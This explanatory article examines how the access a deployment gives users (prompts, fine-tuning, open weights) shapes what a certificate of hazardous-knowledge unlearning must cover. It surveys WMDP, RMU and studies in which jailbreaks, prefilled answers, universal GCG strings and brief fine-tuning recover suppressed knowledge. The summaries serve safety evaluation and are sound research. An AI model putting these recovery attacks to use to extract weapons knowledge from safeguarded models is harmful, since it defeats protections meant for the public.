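# How deployment mode determines what a knowledge-removal certificate must cover

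## What is a knowledge-removal certificate, and what is a deployment mode?

A knowledge-removal certificate is a statement to a regulator or auditor that certain attacks, within a certain budget, cannot recover specified knowledge from an AI language model. The knowledge is hazardous, such as how to enhance a pathogen or attack a power grid. A deployment mode is the way a developer makes a model available, which determines what users can see and change. Some developers only let the public send questions to a model, others will train the model further on a customer's data, and some put the whole model online for anyone to download. One argument in AI safety is that the proof a developer must provide should depend on how much access users get.

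### How a model holds knowledge, and how developers take it out

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text. To train the model, the developer repeatedly runs text through it and adjusts the weights until it predicts the next word well. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained research models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the training text includes virology papers, the weights come to encode some virology.

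A user who wants to know how to make a flu virus spread more easily could type the question into a chat window. This is prompting, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Developers train commercial models to refuse such questions, but a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the refusal, may still produce the answer. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Google Cloud describes supervised fine-tuning as adjusting the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the correct labels. A hospital might fine-tune a model on discharge notes, while the user with the flu question might use virology papers.

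Developers can use data filtering to try to keep the flu answer out of the weights from the start. O'Brien and colleagues checked every training document against a list of biology terms. Their strictest version discarded any document with two or more hits, about 8.4% of the main training set. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program that checked whether they concerned hazardous biology. A model trained on the remaining documents has never seen the papers. But the same team found that it can still use them if somebody pastes them into the prompt, so filtering alone doesn't make a model harmless.

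Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) defines the goal as a model that no longer exhibits or retains what a chosen set of documents contains but performs as well as before on unrelated tasks. Retraining from scratch without those documents would be more direct but costs too much for large models, so developers alter the trained model's weights instead.

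"Retains" is the difficult word in that definition. A model may stop giving the flu answer because the answer is gone from its weights, which is removal, or because something keeps it from coming out, which is suppression. The two can look identical to someone typing questions. Barez and colleagues judge that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask capabilities rather than eliminate them. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when a model's weights are rounded to four bits each, which people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. Rounding adds no knowledge of biology, so any that returns afterward had only been suppressed.

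### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* with 4,157 multiple-choice questions, including 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous knowledge. They cover its precursors, its components and closely related knowledge, on the theory that a model that lacks these will probably lack the most dangerous knowledge too.

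Later versions of the benchmark are smaller. The paper in the conference proceedings, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), describes 3,668 questions. According to project notes reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the team dropped some cybersecurity questions in April 2024 because they were too long and some biology questions because they posed too little risk. Comparing scores therefore requires knowing which set of questions produced them.

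Suppose a model holds the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score *s* implies *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, scored 65.5% on the biology questions when Li and colleagues tested it, which makes *k* 54%. After they applied their unlearning method (CUT, which they soon simplified into RMU), the score fell to 29.3% and *k* to about 6%.

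Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They conclude less from a high score, because a model that knows all the facts may still be unable to combine them into the steps a weapon requires. They also have some evidence that scores on the public questions reflect hazardous knowledge. Their models scored about the same on 122 biology questions held back as too sensitive to publish as they did on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

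That is decent support for WMDP as a research tool, but much weaker support for a certificate. One reason is that a model can score above the 25% floor without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, which the formula converts to 28% of the subject known. They responded by building stricter subsets, including one of 868 questions that leaves out those three other models could guess from the options alone.

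That error makes a model look more dangerous than it is. For a regulator, it is worse if a model looks safer than it is. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score immediately after unlearning can reflect suppression, with the knowledge still recoverable. A low score can also reflect damage to harmless knowledge. When Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, its score on the virology section of MMLU, a general academic test, fell from 52.4% to 22.9% because the procedure had removed introductory virology along with the dangerous part.

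Li and colleagues caution that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety." Several papers nonetheless evaluate unlearning only on WMDP, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks. Li and colleagues had suggested a more cautious official use, in which a score above some threshold would trigger closer examination, such as expert red-teaming. This is much safer than clearing a model because its score is low.

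### What a certificate would have to specify

A certificate, unlike a benchmark score, covers what happens when somebody tries to recover the knowledge, so it has to specify an attacker. Thaker and colleagues observe that most unlearning papers never state their threat model (what the attacker can do). A usable certificate would have to name the attack family (the recovery methods it covers), the attack budget (how many queries, training examples or hours of computing the attacker gets), and the threshold above which the knowledge counts as recovered.

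An invented certificate might state that no method using prompts alone, within 100,000 queries, raises this model's score on the stricter WMDP biology questions above 30%. If "prompts alone" were changed to "fine-tuning on up to ten million tokens", the claim would be a different one about the same model, and much harder to establish.

The threshold also needs a reference point, ideally a comparable model that never trained on the hazardous material. Without this clean baseline, an auditor who sees a score rise during an attack cannot tell whether the attack recovered the old knowledge or taught the subject from scratch. Thaker and colleagues call comparison with a retrained model the gold standard but say it is typically infeasible for large language models.

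Researchers use the word "certificate" for something narrower. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026), it means a technical check on the file a developer is about to release. One version compares that file with what retraining without the deleted data would have produced. That comparison suits privacy law, where the aim is to erase the influence of particular records, but it fits hazardous knowledge less well. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can rebuild a removed capability from the harmless knowledge it keeps, so a model might match its retrained reference perfectly and still work out the flu answer. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a guaranteed minimum number of training updates before an attack succeeds.

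It is unconfirmed whether any regulator or standards body issues a knowledge-removal certificate today, so the term is best read as describing a possible document. *Forgetting That Sticks* warns "practitioners and policymakers relying on unlearning for safety certification," which shows that the idea is in circulation but not that an official scheme exists.

The auditing methods such a scheme would need are still at the research stage. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that WMDP leaves out auditability, and *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls current audits superficial because they typically check a model's outputs without verifying what remains in its internal representations. A regulator could at least inspect more than a customer can, since it may hold the model from both before and after unlearning, while an ordinary user has neither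 (*Deletion You Can Check*, 2026). The auditor's access is therefore separate from the attacker's capabilities, and a certificate should state both.

### Three deployment modes

With a closed API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another), the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send prompts and get replies. OpenAI is moving its business this way. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to its self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. A new self-serve customer can therefore only prompt a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that customers have already fine-tuned stay available until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

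A fine-tuning service also lets customers change a model's weights, though they never hold them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists its own Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro among the models that customers can fine-tune. Google offers the same for Gemini, and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that the customer gets the result as an endpoint, an address they can send prompts to. The provider still decides how much training to sell and can inspect the training data beforehand.

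Anyone with the hardware can run and retrain an open-weight model without involving the provider, and no one monitors the prompts or the training data. Google's Gemma 4 is a current example, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists it in several sizes. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the defining challenge of open models is that they "can be modified arbitrarily by downstream actors."

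A company can use more than one of these modes, and so can a single model. Google sells access to Gemini and offers Gemma as a free download. It will also fine-tune Gemma 4 for a paying customer, but a certificate for Gemma would still have to cover the downloadable version, because an attacker will use whichever route gives the most access. Li and colleagues recommend giving the public an unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virology researchers, the original. A certificate for the unlearned model would not cover the original.

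### The three-part argument and its origin

The strongest version of the argument starts from the purpose of a certificate, which is to inform a regulator about risk. Knowledge that no user can access adds no risk from users. For a closed API, the developer should therefore have to show that prompting cannot elicit the flu answer. It doesn't matter whether the answer remains in the weights, and requiring complete removal could deprive legitimate users of introductory virology without improving safety. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer should have to show only that the answer stays inaccessible after as much training as the service permits, because the provider enforces that limit. Nobody enforces a limit on open weights, so the developer has to show that the removal withstands arbitrary modification. Each requirement includes the previous ones, since anyone who can download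 a model can also prompt and fine-tune it. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a provider can restrict users to the access it has sold them.

The argument goes back to the WMDP paper, which Li and colleagues first released in March 2024, although they did not divide it into three parts. In section 6.1 they claim two benefits for closed models. Unlearning protects against jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model no longer has the dangerous knowledge to reveal, and it reduces the risk from malicious fine-tuning through an API, because the provider can remove the knowledge before serving the model. For open models they claim only that unlearning limits misuse "out of the box", and they concede that it does not address relearning, the recovery of knowledge by further training. In their own test, fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the performance that unlearning had removed.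 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes state-of-the-art unlearning as vulnerable to dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

The weak point in section 6.1 is the claim about fine-tuning through an API. If the provider unlearns before the customer trains, the customer can attempt the same relearning that defeats the method in open models. Li and colleagues answer that a closed provider "can always choose to apply unlearning immediately before model serving", after the customer's training. That may well work, but the provider would then have to unlearn every customer's version separately, and a certificate for the original model would cover none of them. Barez and colleagues instead count relearning as a threat both to open models and to proprietary models that customers can fine-tune. Under their grouping, a fine-tuning service needs its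 own requirement.

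## Why would the certificate depend on what users can do to the model?

A knowledge-removal certificate is easiest to reason about as a sentence with four blanks: for every attack in family *A*, within budget *B*, the model's score on knowledge *K* stays below threshold *T*. If *a*(*M*) stands for model *M* after attack *a*, the claim is that

max Score_K(*a*(*M*)) < *T*,

where the maximum covers every attack in *A* that costs no more than *B*. Because of the maximum, one successful attack makes the certificate false, however many others fail.

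*K* and *T* describe the hazard and can stay the same in every deployment mode, since instructions for enhancing a flu virus are as dangerous in a chat window as on a downloader's own computer. *A* and *B* depend on the deployment mode because they describe the attacker. If customers can only send prompts, *A* doesn't need to include fine-tuning. If a fine-tuning service stops every job at ten million tokens, *B* is ten million tokens, or several times that if customers can start a new job from the model the last one produced.

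The effect of *A* is clearest with a defence that removes nothing. Thaker and colleagues built one for TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to unlearn facts about fictional authors. Their program searches each question and answer for the name of a forbidden author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked every forbidden question when the model had to forget 1% or 5% of the authors, and 99.7% of them when it had to forget 10%. The model still answered questions about the other authors correctly. On a closed API this filter might be enough until a user gets the model to misspell a name, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

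*B* can matter just as much. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, describe one attacker who can only send prompts and read the replies, and another who can download the unlearned weights and retrain them on a single graphics card. They allow the second attacker at most 150 training steps and 400 examples of the removed material. When they applied their own method, PRISM, to a model that had learned the Harry Potter novels, its score on questions about the books fell from 45.9 to 0. After 50 steps of retraining on 200 examples the score was still 0, but after 100 steps it was 24.4. With *T* at 10, a certificate for 50 steps would hold against this attack and a certificate for 100 steps would be false. (The smallest budget at which some attack reaches *T* is the recovery time.)

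Yan and colleagues chose their limits to match a realistic user's resources. Those limits are enough to expose weak methods, since a method that fails within them will also fail beyond them. They don't suit a certificate for open weights, because anyone who has the weights can continue past step 150.

### The cost of assuming the strongest attacker

A regulator could avoid these complications by always demanding protection against the strongest conceivable attacker. Theory about simpler models gives some idea of the storage this could require. The usual privacy definition of unlearning requires a model to nearly match one retrained without the deleted records. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) argues that this definition guards against an attacker who knows every remaining record, including records the system never stored. For linear classifiers, which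 sort items with a straight boundary, meeting the definition exactly requires storing the whole dataset.

Their alternative, system-aware unlearning, considers only what an attacker could find in the system afterward. Let *I*(*S*, *U*) be everything the system holds after it trains on dataset *S* and deletes records *U*. There must be a subset *S′* of *S*, fixed without regard to which deletions will come, such that for every possible *U* and every set of outcomes *F*

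Pr[*I*(*S*, *U*) ∈ *F*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*I*(*S′* \ *U*, ∅) ∈ *F*] + δ,

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε and δ are zero, an attacker who sees the entire system cannot distinguish it from one that trained only on *S′* without the deleted records.

Suppose a system trains on a random sample of its data and discards the rest. When someone asks for a deletion, it retrains on the sample minus that person's record. This fails the usual definition, because retraining from scratch would have drawn a fresh, full-sized sample. Yet an attacker who breaks in learns nothing about the deleted record, and deleting a record outside the sample requires no work. Lu and colleagues also give an exact method for linear classifiers that stores far less than the full dataset.

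This is a precedent for a guarantee that depends on what the attacker can observe, but it doesn't fully support the three-part argument. The results cover removing records from classifiers, not knowledge from language models. The definition also assumes the attacker has the model itself, so it doesn't account for any protection from keeping the weights private.

### From text to weights

Three deployment modes are too coarse for filling in *A*, because two services that both count as a closed API can expose different things.

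| Access | What the user can do | What this adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read replies | Rewording, jailbreaks, long conversations |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model rated each possible next token | Traces of answers the model did not give |
| Start of the answer | Write the first words of the model's reply | A way past the point where refusals usually appear |
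| Adapter training | Train a small set of added weights through the provider | Relearning, within the provider's limits |
| Full training | Train all the weights through the provider | Larger changes, within the same limits |
| Weights | Hold and run the file | Direct edits, inspection of the model's internals, unlimited training |

The access levels in the rows aren't strictly cumulative. A provider can reveal token probabilities without letting users write the start of the model's answer, or the reverse, so a certificate should list the features the service offers. Access also limits which unlearning methods defenders can use. Some methods leave the model unchanged and correct its token probabilities instead, and *CBD* (2026) points out that nobody can use them on a model that returns only text.

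A user who can write the start of the model's answer can be much more likely to recover removed knowledge than one who can only write prompts. Yan and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-parameter model after applying an older unlearning method, SAM+NPO. An automated search for jailbreak prompts never succeeded. Attacks that supplied the first 15 or 20 tokens of a correct answer succeeded 20% to 22% of the time, compared with about 29% before unlearning. The two attacks used somewhat different questions, so the gap between them is approximate. Still, the issuer of a certificate against "prompts" would have to state whether it covers both.

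Thaker and colleagues suggest describing an attacker by four properties: the kind of queries they send, their access to the weights, what the API returns (and how many queries it allows), and whether they can still reach earlier versions of the model. The table covers weights and most of the API. A provider can withhold the weights but has little control over how people word their questions, and Thaker and colleagues note that restricting access to weights may be more realistic than restricting queries.

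Even users with no hostile intent can get around a narrow defence. In another of their TOFU experiments, Thaker and colleagues combined a question about an author the model should have forgotten with a question about one it should remember, in a single prompt. ECO, an unlearning method that classifies each prompt as forbidden or allowed, let the prompt through, and the model named both authors correctly. So for a closed API, *A* has to include every prompt the interface accepts.

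Earlier versions matter because an attacker can compare them with the current one. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attacker who saved a model, or its token probabilities, before the developer deleted some data. Comparing the old and new versions helps the attacker extract the deleted text, even if the developer retrained the model without it. Access that a provider has since withdrawn can therefore still belong in *A*.

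### When one certificate implies another

Suppose attack family *A*₁ is part of *A*₂, and budget *B*₁ is no larger than *B*₂. The highest score in the larger set of attacks cannot be lower than in the smaller one, so a certificate for *A*₂ and *B*₂ also covers *A*₁ and *B*₁, provided *K* and *T* stay the same. A certificate for open weights would therefore also cover a fine-tuning service, and one for a fine-tuning service would also cover prompting.

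Resistance to attacks through an API doesn't imply resistance to fine-tuning. The unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) held up well against four kinds of API attack, including paraphrased questions and jailbreaks, but did worse when the attacker could fine-tune the model on the original material.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, an open model. They then tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which alter a model's weights or internal activations. If *T* is 35% on the WMDP biology questions, six of the eight methods keep the model's score below *T* under the best prompt attack, so the model could keep a certificate limited to those five attacks, but none of the methods keeps the score below *T* under the best tampering attack.

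Representation rerouting, the method that best balanced forgetting and usefulness, scored 26% before any attack, 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% under the best tampering attack. The original model scored 70%. Che and colleagues needed no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning, on at most 128 examples, to recover more than 30 percentage points from every method that had left the model useful. The method TAR had the lowest score under tampering, 36%, but its model struggled to write fluent text. If a certificate didn't also require the model to be useful, the easiest way to earn it would be to break the model.

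Nesting holds for true certificates, but it can fail for test results, because an auditor can run only a sample of the attacks in *A*. An auditor who tests only fine-tuning, because it looks like the strongest attack on open weights, might miss a model's weakness to simpler attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined safeguards that other researchers had built to withstand fine-tuning. Simpler attacks that involved no training raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

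Those safeguards protect a model's refusals and aren't meant to remove knowledge, but unlearning has the same weakness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing an unlearned model's internal activations, again without training, brought its WMDP biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

Che and colleagues got noticeably different results from full fine-tuning and adapter fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning could in principle make any change that an adapter makes. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and Tseng, 2026) addresses this problem with a common test that runs nine kinds of tampering and searches for good settings for each attack on each model. In tests on 21 open-weight models, current defences largely failed under that search. For open weights, an auditor would have to do something similar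 and run the prompt attacks as well.

### Should a closed model face attacks its users cannot run?

A regulator could demand the stronger certificate even for a closed API, because it implies the weaker one. Shankar and colleagues lean toward this for dangerous knowledge. They hold that the right test depends entirely on the attackers a deployment faces. But they set "true forgetting", a match with a clean baseline, as the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, because its attackers range from people with only prompts to people with the weights. None of the methods they reviewed achieves it. A developer whose users have only prompts could fairly object that this standard protects against attacks that require the weights, which those users don't have.

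Che and colleagues have a better reason for tampering with a closed model, which is to learn about prompts nobody has tried. There are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst result from any set of tested prompts is only a lower bound on the worst possible result. Engineers handle a similar uncertainty by designing buildings to carry several times the expected load.

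To see whether tampering is informative in this way, Che and colleagues saved eight versions of the model during each unlearning procedure and added a TAR model released by its developers, for a total of 65 models. They recorded how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's score. Three combined measures accounted for 89% of the variation in these results, whereas about 11 would have been needed if the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses. A model's resistance to one attack therefore helps predict its resistance to others. The measure that accounted for the most variation mainly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks.

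Milder forms of tampering, such as deleting some of the weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. They also improved predictions of the worst prompt result, with the correlation rising from 0.77 for four prompt attacks to 0.83 for a mixture of four attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as a cautious upper estimate of that result. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

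The UK AI Security Institute then supplied prompt attacks that the researchers defending the models had not seen. The correlations were weaker, and fine-tuning matched or beat the new attacks on 60 of the 65 models. The new attacks did better on the other five. Since anyone who can fine-tune a model can also prompt it, those five show that an auditor's sample of attacks can miss a stronger one. The results are also weaker evidence than 65 independent models would provide, because all the models came from the same Llama model and most were successive versions of one another.

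For representation rerouting, these results imply that the worst possible prompt score is at least 28% and, if the pattern holds, at most about 66%. A low score under tampering would be strong evidence for a closed model's certificate, while a high score is mainly a reason to keep searching for prompts. If certification required passing the tampering test at a 35% threshold, all eight methods would fail, including the six that none of the five prompt attacks broke. It makes more sense to require running the test but not passing it, and to leave *A* as it is. The test is also practical, since Che and colleagues' tampering attacks took less computation than the leading prompt attacks.

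The auditor would need more access than the customers have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators can often only send prompts and read replies, and warns that this can leave dangerous capabilities undetected. It proposes three levels of access for evaluators. The highest includes fine-tuning and the model's internal activations, and the paper suggests it for cases where a decision to deploy depends on the result, as it would with a certificate. Such access could leak security-critical information, but developers can reduce that risk by letting evaluators use these tools through an API, without handing over the weights.

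### Testing with held-out facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether a model still contains information that a prompt could extract. They define removal with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, a model trained on the world's text would have slightly different weights. An unlearning procedure *U* has removed the fact if seeing the resulting weights doesn't help anyone guess which year is correct. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) is zero, where *θ* is the trained weights and *Y* is the answer.

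An auditor can use an attack to estimate how much knowledge remains in the weights after unlearning. The developer unlearns a set of independent facts, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. The attacker then trains the model on four fifths of the facts and measures its accuracy on the remaining fifth. This training can't teach the held-out facts, so if the model gets them right, they must already have been in the weights. The test therefore doesn't require a clean baseline.

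Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used 628 facts for training and held out 157. Some sets of facts came from the model's original training: the years of historical events, a range of academic subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. They unlearned the facts as plain text and retrained with multiple-choice questions to make sure they were testing knowledge and not a habit of answering. They considered only unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

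Deeb and Roger measure the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the original training, it was at least 88% with every method. Guessing alone scores 25%, so the recovery rate overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 65%, complete removal would still give a recovery rate of 38%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 80% of the knowledge had come back. By either figure, most of the knowledge was still in the model. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back the historical dates.

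The exception was a set of random birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning just before the experiment. Two of the three methods brought the recovery rate below 35%, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach the model facts about invented authors, which is a reason to discount results on it, including those in *BLADE*.

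They checked the test on models with and without hidden knowledge. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached only 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after training on the others, so the facts were close to independent. They also built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge, by teaching it birthdays in one half of its layers and suppressing them with the other half. Retraining raised its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays from 35% to 83%.

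A model could still pass without having lost the knowledge, for instance if each fact were hidden in a different place. The test also works only for facts where learning one doesn't help with the others, which rules out skills such as programming. This is a serious limit for a certificate about weapons, because making a weapon takes skill as well as facts.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly require removal, since a model could in principle resist every jailbreak with the knowledge still in its weights. They still recommend aiming for removal because resistance to jailbreaks is so hard to measure. RMU withstood many automated attacks before people broke it with handwritten ones. If a model behind a closed API passed the test on held-out facts, its developer would have much less need to search for every dangerous prompt. A failure wouldn't show that the model is unsafe,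 because the facts came back only after training that API customers can't do. But the developer would then have to show, using only prompt attacks, that no customer can extract the facts.

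## Is resistance to prompting enough for a closed API model?

For a closed API, the three-part argument requires only that no prompt brings out the flu answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition called weak unlearning. The unlearned model should respond to every prompt much as a model never trained on the hazardous data would. The definition covers only outputs, so knowledge can stay in the weights as long as no prompt brings it out.

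A closed provider also has defences outside the model. It can filter prompts and replies, search its logs for jailbreak attempts, ban the users responsible, and change the model if a jailbreak succeeds. Li and colleagues propose adding identity checks, so that only verified customers can use a model with its full knowledge. None of this is possible once people have downloaded the weights. A developer can reasonably argue that an undiscovered weakness matters less in a model it can still patch, and that requiring complete removal would rule out every unlearning method now in use.

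### How RMU works

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is a good test of this argument. When Deeb and Roger retrained models treated with RMU, they recovered most of the hidden facts, so any protection RMU gives a closed model comes largely from suppressing knowledge rather than removing it.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU scrambles the activations when the text is hazardous. Li and colleagues begin with two copies of the model, freeze one and train the other. They choose a layer and draw a random direction *u*, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 scaled to length one, which stays fixed throughout. Then they run the trained copy on biology papers of the kind behind the WMDP questions and penalise it by

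*L*_forget = average over tokens *t* of ‖*h*_new(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖²,

where *h*_new(*t*) is the trained copy's activations for token *t* at the chosen layer and *c* is a constant that sets how large the target is. If this penalty fell to zero, every token in every virology paper would have identical activations, and the later layers would have no way to tell one from another. Li and colleagues also found signs that later layers struggle with unusually large activations.

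On its own this penalty could wreck the model, so they add another for ordinary text, which keeps the trained copy close to the frozen one:

*L*_retain = average over tokens *t* of ‖*h*_new(*t*) − *h*_old(*t*)‖².

RMU training minimises *L*_forget + *α*·*L*_retain, and a larger *α* protects ordinary abilities more. The text for *L*_retain comes from Wikipedia, because harmless biology text tended to teach the model what it was supposed to lose. Little in the training therefore preserves harmless virology, which helps explain why RMU also removes introductory virology. Li and colleagues alternate between biology and cybersecurity to unlearn both, and change only three of the model's layers.

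The table shows scores before and after RMU. The first three columns of scores are percentages, and MT-Bench rates conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

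Corrected for guessing, Yi-34B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from about 67% to about 8%, while its MMLU score fell by two points. The older methods did much worse. The best of three left Zephyr-7B at 43.8% on biology, and its conversation score fell to 1.43.

Li and colleagues then looked for the knowledge in the model's activations. They used half of the questions to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct option from a layer's activations, and tested them on the other half. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance. That rules out knowledge in a form that linear probes can easily read, but Deeb and Roger's results show how much a model can hold in other forms.

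Li and colleagues tested RMU's resistance to prompting on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. They used GCG, an automated search that changes an attack string token by token, using the model's gradients to choose the changes. The search got the answers out of the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours on one graphics card. Two questions are very little evidence for a certificate. Li and colleagues also concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes so few layers.

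### Later prompt attacks

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler attacks that any API customer could send. The attacks rewrote the WMDP biology questions as conversations or poems, translated them, removed the technical terms or replaced them with variables, and put irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before them. RMU's score barely moved, and six of the other seven methods also resisted the attacks, although four of those six had removed some of the model's general ability.

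The exception was ELM, which trains a model to answer as it would if a prompt had told it to be a novice. With Hindi filler text in front of the question, an ELM model scored 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. After correcting for guessing, that is more than three quarters of the original knowledge. The linear probes, which had found little in the ELM model without the filler, could also read the answers with it.

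Results for other methods vary as much. One approach leaves the weights alone and steers the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) reports that four kinds of jailbreak, including role-play and instructions to ignore earlier rules, brought such a model back to between 33% and 42% on WMDP cybersecurity questions. The paper's own method, which changes the weights, stayed at or below 25% under all four. TRU, the method in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), also held up well. Its score for unlearning quality on WMDP biology was 7.01 before any attack. The score fell by 0.33 and 0.65 under two jailbreak prompts, and by less than half a point when the questions were in Spanish or Russian.

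RMU did fail against a stronger version of GCG, which searches for one string that works in front of every question. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions to find a 100-token string, and with that string in front, a model scored nearly 55% on WMDP biology. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that the string itself might contain the answers. Picking one of four options takes two bits, so the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

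This shows only that the answers would fit in the string. Ten questions couldn't reveal the answers to the other 1,290, so those would have to come from a model used in the search. They could come from the original model, which the search also uses and which answers many of the questions correctly. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then used it to find an attack string. When they gave the string to the model as it was before this training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that prompts can carry knowledge into a model. The string may also have improved the model's guessing, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

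This attack finds its string using the unlearned model's gradients and the original model's activations, which an API customer doesn't have. The customer would have to find a string on another model and hope it transferred. A regulator should therefore treat a successful attack as a strong warning about a closed model, but not as proof that a customer could do the same.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended scoring

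Most of these scores come from multiple-choice questions, while a person planning an attack would ask for an explanation. This matters because a model can pick the wrong letter for several reasons. Jang and colleagues found that only 40% of RMU's answers were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. They scored every other answer at 25%, the expected result of guessing, so the overall score was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%. Almost half of that score comes from questions the model didn't answer with one of the four letters.

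Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B with both kinds of question. For the open-ended questions, the model wrote its own answer after seeing two examples of the format, and a second model judged whether the correct answer followed from that response. The pass rate was 70% for the original model, 16% after RMU and 38% after ELM.

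The RMU model scored 27% on multiple choice, close to guessing. It would have passed a certificate with a 30% threshold, even though it could still write out the correct answer to about one question in six (12% when Fan and colleagues used another language model as an alternative judge). Some of those answers may come from general knowledge, and a clean baseline would show how many.

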